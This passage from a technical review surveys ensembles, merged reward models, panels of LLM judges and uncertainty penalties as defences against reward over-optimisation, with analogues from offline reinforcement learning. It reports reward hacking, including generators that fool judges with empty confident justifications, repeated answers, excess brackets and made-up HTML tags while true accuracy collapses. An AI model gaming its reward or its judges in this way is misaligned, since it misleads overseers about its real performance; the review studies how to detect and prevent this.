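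The results provide less evidence about full ensembles. To save computation, Ramé and colleagues averaged the scores of only two models, so comparing that ensemble with a merger of six gives merging a large advantage. The fair comparison is with a merger of two, which also did better than the two-model ensemble. They did not test six full models with averaged scores or a penalty for disagreement. PaLM-L supplied both the labels and the verdicts, so any faults in its own preferences don't count as errors in the 79.4% figure.

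### Experts merged into one model

Fu and Xue create the diversity inside a single training run. Their method, UMM-RM, makes eight copies of each feed-forward layer, a standard component of a language model. The copies are called experts. One shared expert processes every token with a weight of 0.75. A small router picks two, four or six of the other seven for each token, and these divide the remaining 0.25 between them. Because the router sends different tokens to different experts, identical copies gradually become different. After training on human comparisons, Fu and Xue merge the eight experts into one layer:

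merged layer = 0.75 · shared expert + Σ gₑ · expertₑ, where the gₑ add up to 0.25.

A short further round of training on 1,000 comparisons sets the weights gₑ. They start at about 0.036 each and probably stay nearly equal, because in at most 200 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001, an optimiser such as Adam could make any two of them differ by only about 4%. In practice, the merged layer is therefore three quarters shared expert and one quarter plain average.

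Training UMM-RM took about 2 hours, compared with 1 hour for a single scorer and 4 hours for four separate ones, and scoring was as fast as with a single model. GPT-4.1 nano compared answers from generators trained on the different scorers. With six active experts, UMM-RM won 36.4% of comparisons with a single scorer and lost 21.3%, and the rest were ties. Against the mean of four full models, it won 22.0% and lost 17.6%. With four active experts, it won only 11.8% against that mean and lost 17.1%, so its advantage over a full ensemble is small and depends on the settings.

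Giving the shared expert a weight of 0.75 produced the highest peak in the gold score, but the score then declined, and a weight of 0.5 gave a better score at the end of training. Merging may reduce protection against over-optimisation, since with six active experts the unmerged version's gold score generally kept rising, while the merged version's fell after its peak.

The single scorer was also a weak baseline. It picked the more helpful answer in only 44.6% of comparisons from a standard dataset, which is worse than guessing. The mean of four scorers reached 55.0%, and UMM-RM with six active experts reached 57.6%. All of these scorers were weak, so the result may not carry over to good reward models.

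### How far the results can be compared

The table lists each method's cost while scoring, leaving aside the cost of training.

| Method | Cost of scoring | Source of diversity | Baseline | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three heads, minimum (Ahmed and colleagues) | One network, one pass | Random starting heads | Three full models | Similar gold scores |
| Three adapters, mean (Zhang, Chen and colleagues) | One network plus adapters, three passes | Separate adapters and heads | Three full models, best-of-n only | Similar win rates |
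| Five adapters with penalty (Zhai and colleagues) | One network plus adapters, five passes | Adapters pushed apart in training | One full model | Higher gold scores |
| WARM, six models (Ramé and colleagues) | One network, one pass | Data order, settings, starting checkpoint | Best single model | Won 79.4% of comparisons |
| UMM-RM, six active experts (Fu and Xue) | One network, one pass | Routing of tokens between experts | Mean of four full models | Won 22.0%, lost 17.6% |

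The reported effects can't be used to rank the methods, because the baselines, generators and measures of quality differ. WARM's 79.4% win rate was measured against a single scorer, while UMM-RM's 22.0% was measured against an ensemble, with most comparisons tied. Fu and Xue compared the two methods directly and found that UMM-RM with four or six active experts generally reached higher gold scores. However, their version of WARM merged only three models, and they ran this test with one small base model.

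Three of the studies tested ensembles of at least three full models, and in each a design that needed less compute or memory did about as well or slightly better. The full models shared their pretraining, and Google's measurements suggest that only about 11% of a score's variance is then specific to one member, so these ensembles had little diversity to lose. None of the studies compared a lighter design with full models whose pretraining differed, where sharing a network should hurt performance most.

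Google trained Gemma 3, a family of open models released in 2025, using reinforcement learning with rewards that included weight-averaged reward models trained on human feedback. The technical report doesn't compare this with the same training using a single reward model, so it is evidence that the method is practical for a released model, but not that it improved Gemma 3.

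## Panels of different language models as judges

In a panel of judges, engineers prompt language models from different developers to grade the same answer, hoping that models with different designs and training data will make different mistakes. The members are less alike than those of ensembles that share a network to save computation. Google's five T5 models learned the same exploits even though each was pretrained separately, but they had the same architecture and drew on the same collection of text. Mixing model families is a stronger test of whether diversity removes shared errors.

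### How often different models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the answers of 71 language models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong options would agree 33% of the time. On a second set, with 349 models and about 12,000 questions that mostly had ten options, models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Some of this agreement arises because question writers include tempting wrong options on purpose, but shared errors weaken a panel whatever their cause.

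Choosing models from different companies helped only a little. In the first set, two models from the same company agreed on their shared mistakes about 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies, after allowing for accuracy. Accuracy mattered much more in that set, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than two average ones. In the second set, a shared company added about 7 points, a shared architecture about 8 and high accuracy about 5. An engineer who picks the best model from each of several companies may therefore end up with models whose remaining errors coincide. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also reports that models' mistakes become more similar as their capability increases.

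Two models with different names can behave almost identically as judges. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how such overlap affects a panel. The nine judges came from seven families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They were tested on four tasks. MNLI and SNLI ask whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. AlphaNLI asks which of two explanations fits a story better, and RewardBench asks which of two answers is better. On three of the four tasks, 100 people had labelled each item, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the majority label.

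The last column of the table shows how accurate a majority vote would be in a simulation where the judges make their errors independently. For the three tasks with human labels, the simulation gives each judge its own error rates for easy, medium and hard items, to account for some items being hard for every judge.

| Task | Equivalent number of independent judges | Best single judge | Majority of nine | Majority if errors were independent |
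|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

The panel beat its average member by about 4.5 points on MNLI. But it barely beat the best judge on that task, and it did worse than the best judge on the other three. Comparing the panel with the best judge is slightly harsh, because an engineer would need correct answers to know which judge was best.

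The correlation between two judges' errors on MNLI averaged 0.39, so adding more judges of the same kind could not make the panel equivalent to more than about 2.6 independent judges. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such item on average. Human annotators disagreed about many of these items, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the panel was still equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges.

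Using judges from different model families made little difference. The correlation between judges' errors was about 0.44 for pairs from the same company and 0.39 for pairs from different companies, though the panel had only two same-company pairs. The three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the remaining seven were equivalent to 1.93 independent judges, slightly fewer than the roughly 2.1 expected from a typical seven of the nine.

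This need not contradict the Google experiments, in which separately pretrained models clearly helped more than copies of one pretrained model. Two models from one company often have separate pretraining too, so using models from different companies may add little further diversity.

Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering raised the average correlation on MNLI to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Changing the wording of the prompt or the order of the labels had almost no effect on the correlation.

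### Judges that reward their own mistakes

Correlated errors also matter when the generator is a language model, because the judge will mark a wrong answer as correct if it makes the same mistake. Kim and colleagues tested this by using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. It understated the accuracy of better models because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever its own answer was wrong.

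Goel and colleagues studied judges that grade written answers using only their own knowledge. They first needed a measure of similarity that did not simply reflect accuracy, since two good models agree often just by being right. For each question, they calculated the probability that two models would choose the same option if each drew its answer from its own stated probabilities. They averaged this over all questions to get the observed agreement, and then computed

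similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if their mistakes were unrelated. Suppose two models each give the correct option an average probability of 80% on questions with four options. By chance they agree on the correct option with probability 0.64 and on a wrong one with probability 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or 0.013, for a total of 0.653. Similarity is 0 when the models agree no more than chance and 1 when they agree completely. If their observed agreement is 0.75, their similarity is (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.28.

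Nine judges then graded 39 models on questions that also had a multiple-choice version with known answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself. After controlling for the models' true accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although their accuracies on the multiple-choice version were 41% and 51%.

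Leaving the generator off the panel doesn't remove the bias, since other models can share its mistakes. A diverse panel should reduce the bias that comes from one judge's resemblance to the generator, but it can't correct a mistake that the generator shares with every judge.

### Why a search makes shared errors worse

None of these measurements used answers optimised to fool the judges. They show that different model families share many ordinary errors, but not whether a generator can find answers that fool the whole panel. The panel could be harder or easier to fool than its rate of shared errors suggests. Optimisation might find exploits that work on only one model, as when Bukharin and colleagues searched for answers that one reward model scored highly and another scored poorly. Or it might find the few answers that fool every judge, in which case even a low rate of shared error is dangerous.

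Suppose one wrong answer in twenty fools all nine judges, roughly the share of MNLI items on which all nine were wrong. Among 32 unrelated wrong answers, the chance that at least one fools the whole panel is 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%. If the judges' errors were independent and each judge was fooled a third of the time, a wrong answer would fool all nine about once in 20,000 tries, and the chance for 32 answers would be under 0.2%. A training run scores far more than 32 answers and makes high-scoring patterns more common.

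### A mixed panel in a long training run

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested a panel of different language models as judges under optimisation pressure. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Because GSM8K has known answers, they could track true accuracy while keeping the answers out of the reward.

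For each problem, the generator writes six solutions. A judge receives the problem, a solution and the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the judge gives to "Yes". Training makes solutions with above-average rewards more probable.

At first, this worked well with a single judge, the generator itself. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, closely matching a run that used the known answers as its reward. But when Rentschler and Roberts trained for much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic, repeated the final answer and included empty justifications such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". The researchers attribute this to acquiescence bias, a tendency to agree with whatever a question suggests.

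They then replaced the single judge with four models from different families: the generator itself and fixed copies of Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo. The reward was the average of the four log-probabilities:

reward = ¼ · ( log p₁ + log p₂ + log p₃ + log p₄ ),

where p₁ to p₄ are the probabilities that the four judges give to "Yes". The reward became noticeably smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The generator again found empty patterns of reasoning, and most of the judges accepted them.

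This result is stronger than it may look, because Rentschler and Roberts averaged the judges' log-probabilities, which is a fairly cautious rule. Suppose three judges give a bad solution a 99% chance of being correct and the fourth gives it 1%. The average log-probability is −1.16, the same as if all four had said 31%. An honest solution that gets 70% from every judge scores higher, at −0.36. A plain average of the probabilities would rank the bad solution higher, by 74.5% to 70%. Since one judge's firm "No" can be enough to make a bad solution lose under the log-probability rule, the collapse suggests that none of the four judges firmly rejected the exploits.

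The test doesn't rule out that a better panel would work. The judges were small models, and one of them, SmolLM3, had already proved exploitable when it was the only judge, with accuracy peaking and then declining. A quarter of the reward came from the generator judging its own output. The training objective also had no KL penalty. In the gold-model simulation of Coste and colleagues, conservative ensembles needed a small KL penalty to eliminate over-optimisation, and the same might be true here. The experiment shows that a mixed panel wasn't enough by itself, but it might still help when combined with other defences.

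Changing the question, a form of score-time augmentation, might also reduce an error that every judge shares. If all the judges tend to answer "Yes", this tendency would lower the score when they are asked "Is the answer wrong?", so averaging over both questions would cancel part of it. The reward in the paper allows for several questions, but the panel test used only the simple "Yes" reward.

### Showing the judge a few correct answers

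Giving a single judge a few correct answers preserved accuracy much better than adding judges. Rentschler and Roberts included the correct answer in the judge's input for a random fraction of the training problems. Accuracy stayed stable through the long run when they did this for 10% of problems, and declined only slightly when they did it for 1%.

The logarithm in the reward may explain how one problem in a hundred could outweigh the other ninety-nine, though the paper does not test this. Suppose the judge gives an honest solution a 95% chance of being correct and an empty but confident one (the exploit) 99%. On each ordinary problem, the exploit gains log(0.99/0.95), or 0.041 points, over the honest solution. On a problem where the judge detects that the exploit's answer is wrong, it might give only 1%, and the exploit loses log(0.95/0.01), or 4.55 points. Over a hundred problems, one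 of them of this second kind, the exploit gains about 4.1 points and loses 4.6, so honest solutions do better overall. If the reward were the probability itself, the exploit would gain 4.0 points and lose only 0.9.

Another possible explanation is that the generator was also the judge in these runs, so each training step changed the judge too. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the known answers anchor the judge's standard of correctness. It is uncertain whether 1% would be enough for a separate, fixed judge. The researchers did not combine a panel with known answers, so it is also uncertain whether a panel would do even better with a few of them.

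A judge with access to the correct answer can still be fooled. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also describes training on GSM8K with a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that was given the true answer to every problem and graded each solution from 1 to 5. Without any penalty on the generator's movement, the judge's grades rose sharply while accuracy on test problems peaked early. The generator had learned to get high grades by using excessive brackets and made-up HTML tags.

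A KL penalty and gradient regularisation both prevented the worst of this, but gradient regularisation gave better final accuracy. It steers training away from parameter settings where small changes have large effects on the objective. With gradient regularisation, a weaker judge did as well as a stronger judge without it. Correct answers therefore help only if the judge uses them. Where possible, it is safer to have a program compare the final number with the known answer, because this uses the same information and can't be fooled by brackets.

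### Reward models from several families

Best-of-n puts less optimisation pressure on a panel than a long training run does. Afrin and Shihab audited best-of-n using reward models instead of prompted judges, and estimated that four reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. Two of the four were built on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral. The answers came from two small generators, and a separate reward model from the Llama family served as the proxy for true quality.

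With 32 candidates, using four scorers instead of one reduced the overstatement of the winner's quality by 33% for one generator and 46% for the other. But the quality gap between the winner and the best candidate shrank by only 10% and 16%.

Mixing model families may have helped somewhat. A pair of DeBERTa models was equivalent to 1.13 to 1.16 independent scorers. If every pair in a panel of four had the same implied error correlation, the panel would have been equivalent to only about 1.2 or 1.3. However, the audit included no panel of four models from one family and no pair from two families, and Afrin and Shihab say it supports no conclusion about the benefit of mixing families.

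The Llama-based model may also be a poor measure of true quality. Afrin and Shihab compared two outside reward models from different families and found that their scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. The two models tended to rank open-ended answers in opposite orders, so whether a panel appeared to work could depend on which model was used to measure quality.

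In their test on GSM8K problems, which have known answers, Afrin and Shihab also separated the effect of a panel's size from the effect of which models were on it. They tested all 31 possible panels of their five reward models, from single models to all five, on the same candidates. This let them compare the full panel with the average single model, not just with one that happened to be good or bad.

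The full panel increased correct selections by only 2.8 percentage points, but it reduced overstatement much more clearly, by 0.107 (95% interval 0.080 to 0.139).

This test could barely distinguish between the aggregation rules. Out of 120 problems, the mean selected a correct answer for 12, while the minimum, the disagreement penalty and weights based on the error covariances each did so for 13. CARE, which tries to model the errors judges share, selected a correct answer for 11, and the best single model for 9. The test also covered only one task and one weak generator, with 360 million parameters, so the choice of rule may matter more elsewhere.

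Afrin and Shihab also tried to turn their theory into a guarantee for this task, using measured errors to calculate a limit on how much the selected answer could be overrated. With 80 pairs of answers, the limit was no tighter than the range of possible scores, and they estimate that a useful one would need about 100,000 pairs. A small set of known answers can therefore show whether a panel helps on average, but guaranteeing that the panel is safe to optimise against requires a far larger set.

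### Weights fitted to trusted answers

A few known answers can also determine how much to trust each member of a panel. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, did this with four small language models on GSM8K. SLOP stands for "sharpened logarithmic opinion pool". The models do not grade solutions in words. Each one scores a solution by the average log-probability it assigns to the solution's tokens, so a solution scores highly if the model might well have written it. The combined score is

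S(y) = ω₁s₁(y) + ω₂s₂(y) + ω₃s₃(y) + ω₄s₄(y) − s₁(y),

where s₁ to s₄ are the four models' scores, ω₁ to ω₄ are their weights, and model 1 wrote the candidates. The last term allows for the fact that the candidates already reflect that model's preferences. The weights may be negative and need not add up to 1.

Wang and colleagues drew up to 200 candidates for each of 200 problems with known answers, and adjusted the weights step by step to maximise the chance of selecting a correct answer. They then tested the weights on the remaining 1,119 problems. The table gives accuracy averaged over different numbers of candidates. The fourth column shows the best performer among the single models and their unweighted sum, which can be identified only from the test results.

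| Model that wrote the candidates | No selection | Equal weights | Best score without fitted weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 55.5% | 59.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 56.0% | 63.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 71.6% | 75.5% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.3% | 84.5% | 84.3% |

Fitted weights beat equal weights by 5 to 10 points for the three weaker generators, but much of that gain probably came from finding out which model to trust. When Gemma wrote the candidates, the fitted weights were 33.9 for Phi-3.5, by far the strongest of the four models, and 10.2, 2.6 and about zero for the others. When Phi-3.5 wrote the candidates, fitted weights did not improve on equal weights.

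Kohli found little benefit from weighting judges by their accuracy, partly because no single strong model dominated the panel. On MNLI, all nine judges were between 64% and 72% accurate, and weighting raised the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 72.2%. Across all four tasks, the methods that gave stable results recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlated errors.

Wang and colleagues also calculated weights directly from the average scores of correct and incorrect solutions and the covariances between models. The formula is optimal if the scores are normally distributed, but it needs accurate covariances. For Gemma's candidates it gave 43.4%, no better than picking a candidate at random, apparently because the models' scores were nearly interchangeable, so small errors in the estimates produced very different weights. For Qwen3's candidates it did almost as well as fitting the weights.

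Fitted weights can cancel an error that every member shares, which a mean or a minimum can't. Suppose one scorer's output is quality plus a bonus for length, and another's is half of quality plus the same bonus. Their mean keeps the whole bonus. Subtracting the second score from the first leaves half of quality and no bonus, so the ranking is perfect. This works only if the ratio of error to quality differs between the members' scores, and those ratios can be worked out with trusted answers but not from the scores alone. Several of the fitted weights in SLOP were negative, including Gemma's weight of −9.4 with Qwen2's candidates.

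A negative weight is risky once training begins, however, because it rewards the generator for answers that one of the models scores badly. Bukharin and colleagues used a reward of this form, one reward model's score minus a multiple of another's, to find answers that the first model wrongly scored highly. SLOP only selects from candidates that a fixed generator has already written, so it has limited scope to find such answers. In a training run, the generator could learn to write them, and an engineer would need new trusted answers to check whether weights fitted to the old candidates still worked.

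## Design and control problems where the true outcome can be measured

Researchers who train simulated robots can check a scorer without another learned model, because they can run the robot's policy in a physics simulator and measure its performance. Here the generator is the policy, a rule that picks an action, such as the force on each joint, from the robot's current state. Its true quality is its return, the total reward it earns over a run. The scorer is a neural network that predicts either the return or the robot's movements, from which a program can calculate the return.

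### Policies that exploit a learned simulator

Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, let policies practise inside a learned copy of the physics simulator. They repeated three steps:

1. Run the current policy in the physics simulator and record what happens, usually for 3,000 time steps.
2. Train a network on all the records to predict how the state changes after an action.
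3. Improve the policy on imagined runs, in which the network predicts every next state.

With a single network, the third step over-optimised the policy. On a simulated swimmer, the predicted return rose while the return in the physics simulator fell. Held-out prediction error does little to reveal this, because the policy moves towards states for which the network had little data.

Kurutach and colleagues then trained several networks on the same records, varying only the starting weights and the order of the data. At each imagined step, a randomly chosen network predicted the next state. Returns improved as the number of networks rose from 1 to 5, 10 and 20, most clearly on the harder robots. They also stopped the third step when fewer than 70% of the networks predicted that the policy was still improving.

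The way they combined the networks mattered. A simulated two-legged runner still got worse late in training when the next state was the mean or median of five predictions. Suppose a robot must jump a 10-centimetre gap, and five networks predict jumps of 6, 8, 11, 13 and 15 centimetres. The mean is 10.6, so the robot always gets across in imagined runs that use it. If a randomly chosen network predicts each step instead, the robot falls in two runs out of five, and the policy learns that the jump is risky.

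Using one randomly chosen network for a whole run also allowed over-optimisation. This amounts to averaging the networks' returns, so it is the closest equivalent to averaging the scores of several reward models. The more successful version, which changes networks at every step, has no obvious counterpart for a reward model that scores only the finished answer.

These policies also benefited from fresh physics simulator data in every round. Stopping the third step according to the true return was not the best rule, because it made the policy too cautious to collect useful data. For text, fresh data would mean new comparisons of the current generator's answers, which cost far more than simulator runs.

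### A penalty for uncertain predictions

Without fresh data, a policy needs some other reason to avoid states that the network predicts badly. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, trained policies on a fixed set of records and subtracted a penalty for uncertainty:

penalised reward = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a),

where r is the reward for action a in state s and u is an upper limit on the network's error about what happens next. The weight λ converts that error into lost return.

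If u really is an upper limit, the method comes with a guarantee. For every policy π,

true return of the chosen policy ≥ true return of π − 2λ · (total u that π meets in imagined runs).

The proof has three steps. The penalty is at least as large as any overestimate, so a policy's penalised return never exceeds its true return. The chosen policy has the highest penalised return. Any other policy's penalised return is below its true return by at most twice its total penalty (λ times its total u), because the network may underestimate the return by up to that amount and the penalty is then subtracted. If a policy has a true return of 100 and a total penalty of 5, its penalised return is at least 90, so the chosen policy's true return must also be at least 90.

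Nobody has such an upper limit for a neural network, so Yu and colleagues used an estimate. Each of the five networks in their ensemble predicts a range for the next state, and u is the widest of these ranges. They also tried the disagreement between the networks' predictions, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as the typical measure in such methods. The guarantee doesn't hold for either estimate, because the networks can all predict narrow ranges, agree with each other and still be wrong.

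The table shows average returns in the physics simulator. In the first two tasks, the robot has to do what it was doing in the records. In the last two, the robot runs forwards in the records but is rewarded for jumping or for running at a 30-degree angle.

| Method | Runner | Walker | Runner, jumping | Four-legged robot, 30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, no penalty | 2,247 | 500 | −69 | −720 |
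| Ensemble, no penalty | 5,598 | 1,022 | 2,971 | 14 |
| Ensemble, disagreement penalty | 6,449 | 1,924 | 3,577 | 2,256 |
| Ensemble, widest-range penalty | 6,406 | 1,916 | 4,017 | 2,531 |
| Ensemble, penalty from the true error | 6,984 | not tested | 3,819 | not tested |

An ensemble more than doubled the return on the first two tasks even without a penalty. The penalty mattered most on the last task, where the unpenalised ensemble achieved almost nothing. The penalty's effect on jumping is harder to judge, because a second unpenalised version averaged −981 with a standard deviation of 5,625. Penalties based on the network's true error did little better than those based on estimated error, so the estimates were good enough for these tasks.

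These defences worked only within limits, however. When Yu and colleagues asked the four-legged robot to run at 60 degrees, it earned a return of 841, less than half the best in the records, and at 90 degrees it earned −503. The penalty also lowered performance on one of 12 standard datasets, in which half the records came from a fully trained one-legged hopper and half from a less skilled one. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100, the penalised policy scored 24, the unpenalised one 56 and simple imitation of the records 112.

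*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) extends the method beyond simulation, combining the same kind of penalty with PPO to train policies for physical robots.

The results support penalising disagreement in reinforcement learning, as Coste and colleagues did with reward models. But Yu and colleagues chose the penalty weight λ for each dataset by comparing final scores in the physics simulator. An engineer working with text would need a round of human judgements for each value of λ they tested.

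### How many value estimates the minimum needs

A policy can also exploit a network that predicts return directly. Such a network estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward after action a in state s, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. Training moves each estimate towards

target = r + γ · Q(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state in the records and a′ is the action the policy would take there. If the records contain nothing like a′, the network has to guess its value, and the policy favours actions for which the guess is too high. With γ = 0.99, an overestimate of 10 points adds 9.9 points to the target for the previous step, and the error spreads backwards from there. A language reward model has no such loop, because its labels come from outside.

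An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, trained N value networks and used the lowest estimate both in the networks' training target and as the quantity the policy maximises. Adding networks makes this method more cautious. If the estimates are normally distributed, the expected minimum is about 0.6 standard deviations below the mean for N = 2, 1.6 for N = 10 and 3.0 for N = 500.

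Using larger ensembles instead of the usual two networks raised the average score over 18 datasets from 16.2 to 84.5, on the same scale from 0 to 100. Some robots needed far more members than others. The last column of the table gives the numbers for a diversified version, which averaged 85.2.

| Robot | Members, plain minimum | Members, diversified |
|---|---|---|
| Two-legged runner | 10 | 10 |
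| Walker | 20, or 100 with expert records | 10 |
| One-legged hopper | 200 or 500 | 50 |

An and colleagues traced the need for so many members to the slopes of their estimates. Training makes the members agree on recorded actions. If an action then moves a small distance k in direction w, the variance of their estimates is approximately

k² · (variance of the members' slopes along w).

Suppose every ensemble member scores a recorded action at 50 and adds 5 points for each unit of extra force. Their scores are still identical at higher force, so taking the minimum doesn't stop the policy from increasing the force, however many members there are.

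The diversified version adds a term to the loss that penalises similar slopes in the ensemble members' estimates at recorded actions. The estimates can then match at those actions but differ at others. Rewarding different estimates instead did not work. On one dataset it gave returns between 20 and 511, compared with 5,236 for penalising similar slopes, because it also made the estimates differ at recorded actions.

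The same problem occurs in text when every reward model adds about a point for each extra sentence. Diversifying the models' slopes addresses this more directly than diversifying their parameters, which Zhai and colleagues did with adapters. But it would be harder to apply to text because words don't vary continuously as forces do. It could also make the models disagree about changes that really improve an answer. An and colleagues' experiments cover only robots, and they too used simulator results to choose the ensemble size and the strength of the new term.

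### Why the members need separate targets

An and colleagues trained all members of the ensemble towards the same target, the lowest estimate among them. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) showed in *Why So Pessimistic?* that training members towards a shared cautious target can raise the final estimate instead of lowering it.

In an analysis of very wide networks using the rule "mean minus standard deviation", each estimate depends on estimates for other states, with weights that can be negative. When ensemble members share targets, training computes the standard deviation at each state and then combines the results using these weights. If the standard deviations are 1 and 2 and the weights are 1 and −0.8, the penalty is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, which is a bonus of 0.6. When each member learns from its own estimates, training combines the errors first and then computes the standard deviation. If the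 errors are unrelated, the penalty in the same example is √(1² + 1.6²), or about 1.9. It can never become a bonus, because a standard deviation can't be negative. In 221 of 1,000 simulations of a simple problem, shared targets produced a bonus for at least one action.

The difference was very large when a four-legged robot had to find its way through a maze using records of other routes, with a reward only near the goal. The table gives scores out of 100 for ensembles with separate targets.

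| Maze and records | Best earlier method in the comparison | 4 members | 64 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, first set | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| Large, first set | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Large, second set | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

With shared targets, ensembles of both sizes failed completely on these mazes, whether they used the minimum or the mean minus a standard deviation. The programs differed by only two lines of code. On the easier running tasks, ensembles of four with a shared minimum did as well as ensembles of four with separate targets, which helps explain how An and colleagues got good results with shared targets.

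Ghasemipour and colleagues also tested three designs that use less compute and whose members share most of their parameters, including one network with several heads. These were competitive on the running tasks but failed in the mazes under most settings. In the tests on text, by contrast, several heads or adapters did about as well as full reward models. One possible reason is that value networks learn from their own estimates, so any error the members share can grow as it passes from state to state.

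The maze results show that an ensemble can do well on easy tests and fail on harder ones. They are not evidence that reward models need different pretraining, because the flaw in shared targets doesn't affect reward models trained on human comparisons, which already have separate training runs and fixed labels.

### Averaging value estimates over shifted images

Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus (2020), in *Image Augmentation Is All You Need*, applied augmentation to value networks that see the robot only through a camera. Their method, DrQ, pads each 84-by-84 image by 4 pixels on every side and cuts out a random 84-by-84 section, which shifts the picture by up to 4 pixels. It then uses the shifted copies in two places:

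- The target averages the value estimates for two shifted copies of the next image.
- The loss averages the errors on two shifted copies of the current image, both compared with the same target.

Shifting an image slightly doesn't change which action is best, but many other alterations would. Kostrikov and colleagues warn that alterations that are harmless when labelling photographs can change the reward in a control task.

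Without image shifts, returns fell as the image-processing part of the network grew from 220,000 to 2.4 million parameters, a sign of overfitting, but all sizes did about equally well with shifts. After 100,000 simulator steps on a walking task, DrQ earned 612, compared with 428 for the best competing method that used images and 604 for a policy that received the robot's exact position and speed. Shifting the images was enough to make the method competitive, and averaging the targets and losses improved it further.

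This is direct evidence that augmentation can improve a scorer enough to raise true quality, but it tests resistance to exploitation less strongly. The policy can't set pixel values directly, as a CLIP-guided search can, because the simulator draws every image. The policy also keeps collecting new experience, which corrects the network's overestimates of some actions. For text, the closest parallel is Wu and colleagues' training on paraphrases, which preserve quality less reliably than a 4-pixel shift does.

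### Designs chosen from a fixed dataset

In design problems, the candidate is an object, such as a robot's shape or a DNA sequence, and there is no sequence of future states. An engineer trains a network on a fixed set of designs with measured results, then searches for the design with the highest predicted result. *Design-Bench* (2022) provides standard tasks of this kind from biology, materials science and robotics, with reference implementations of the main methods, including gradient ascent on one network and on the mean or minimum of an ensemble's predictions.

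Only some of these tasks score designs without relying on a learned model. The robot-shape tasks use a physics simulator, and one DNA task uses laboratory measurements of every possible eight-letter sequence. The superconductor task scores new materials with another learned model, so it has the same weakness as a gold reward model.

*Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2021) proposes a single cautious network as the alternative to an ensemble. During training, gradient ascent looks for designs near the dataset that the network rates highly. An added term in the loss then lowers the predictions for those designs relative to the designs in the dataset:

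added loss = α · (average prediction for designs found by ascent − average prediction for recorded designs).

This resembles adversarial training, except that nobody checks whether the designs are bad, so the network learns to give low scores to good new designs as well as exploits. An ensemble with a disagreement penalty lowers the scores only of designs on which its members disagree, so it can accept a new design that they all rate highly, whether or not the design is good.

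Control experiments directly compare the two approaches, using a simulator to measure the results. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) adds a similar term to a value network's loss, lowering the estimates for actions the policy would choose. Across An and colleagues' 18 datasets, CQL's average score was 73.7, compared with 84.5 for the plain minimum of the ensemble's estimates. The policy trained with the ensemble also chose actions further from those in the data, which suggests that CQL's penalty excluded some good actions.

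The order of CQL and the plain minimum reversed on a small set of human demonstrations, in which people used a robotic hand to turn a pen. In An and colleagues' own runs, CQL scored 35.2, the plain minimum 9.5 and the diversified ensemble 52.1. The dataset had only 5,000 recorded steps, probably too few for the plain ensemble to detect its mistakes.

Combining an ensemble with a conservative term doesn't always help. When An and colleagues raised the number of networks in CQL from 2 to 100, its score on one hopper dataset fell from 61.9 to 43.7. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that a conservative term could be necessary when the records showed only expert behaviour. In the large mazes, where the records were more varied, their 64-member ensembles did best with a very small term or none.

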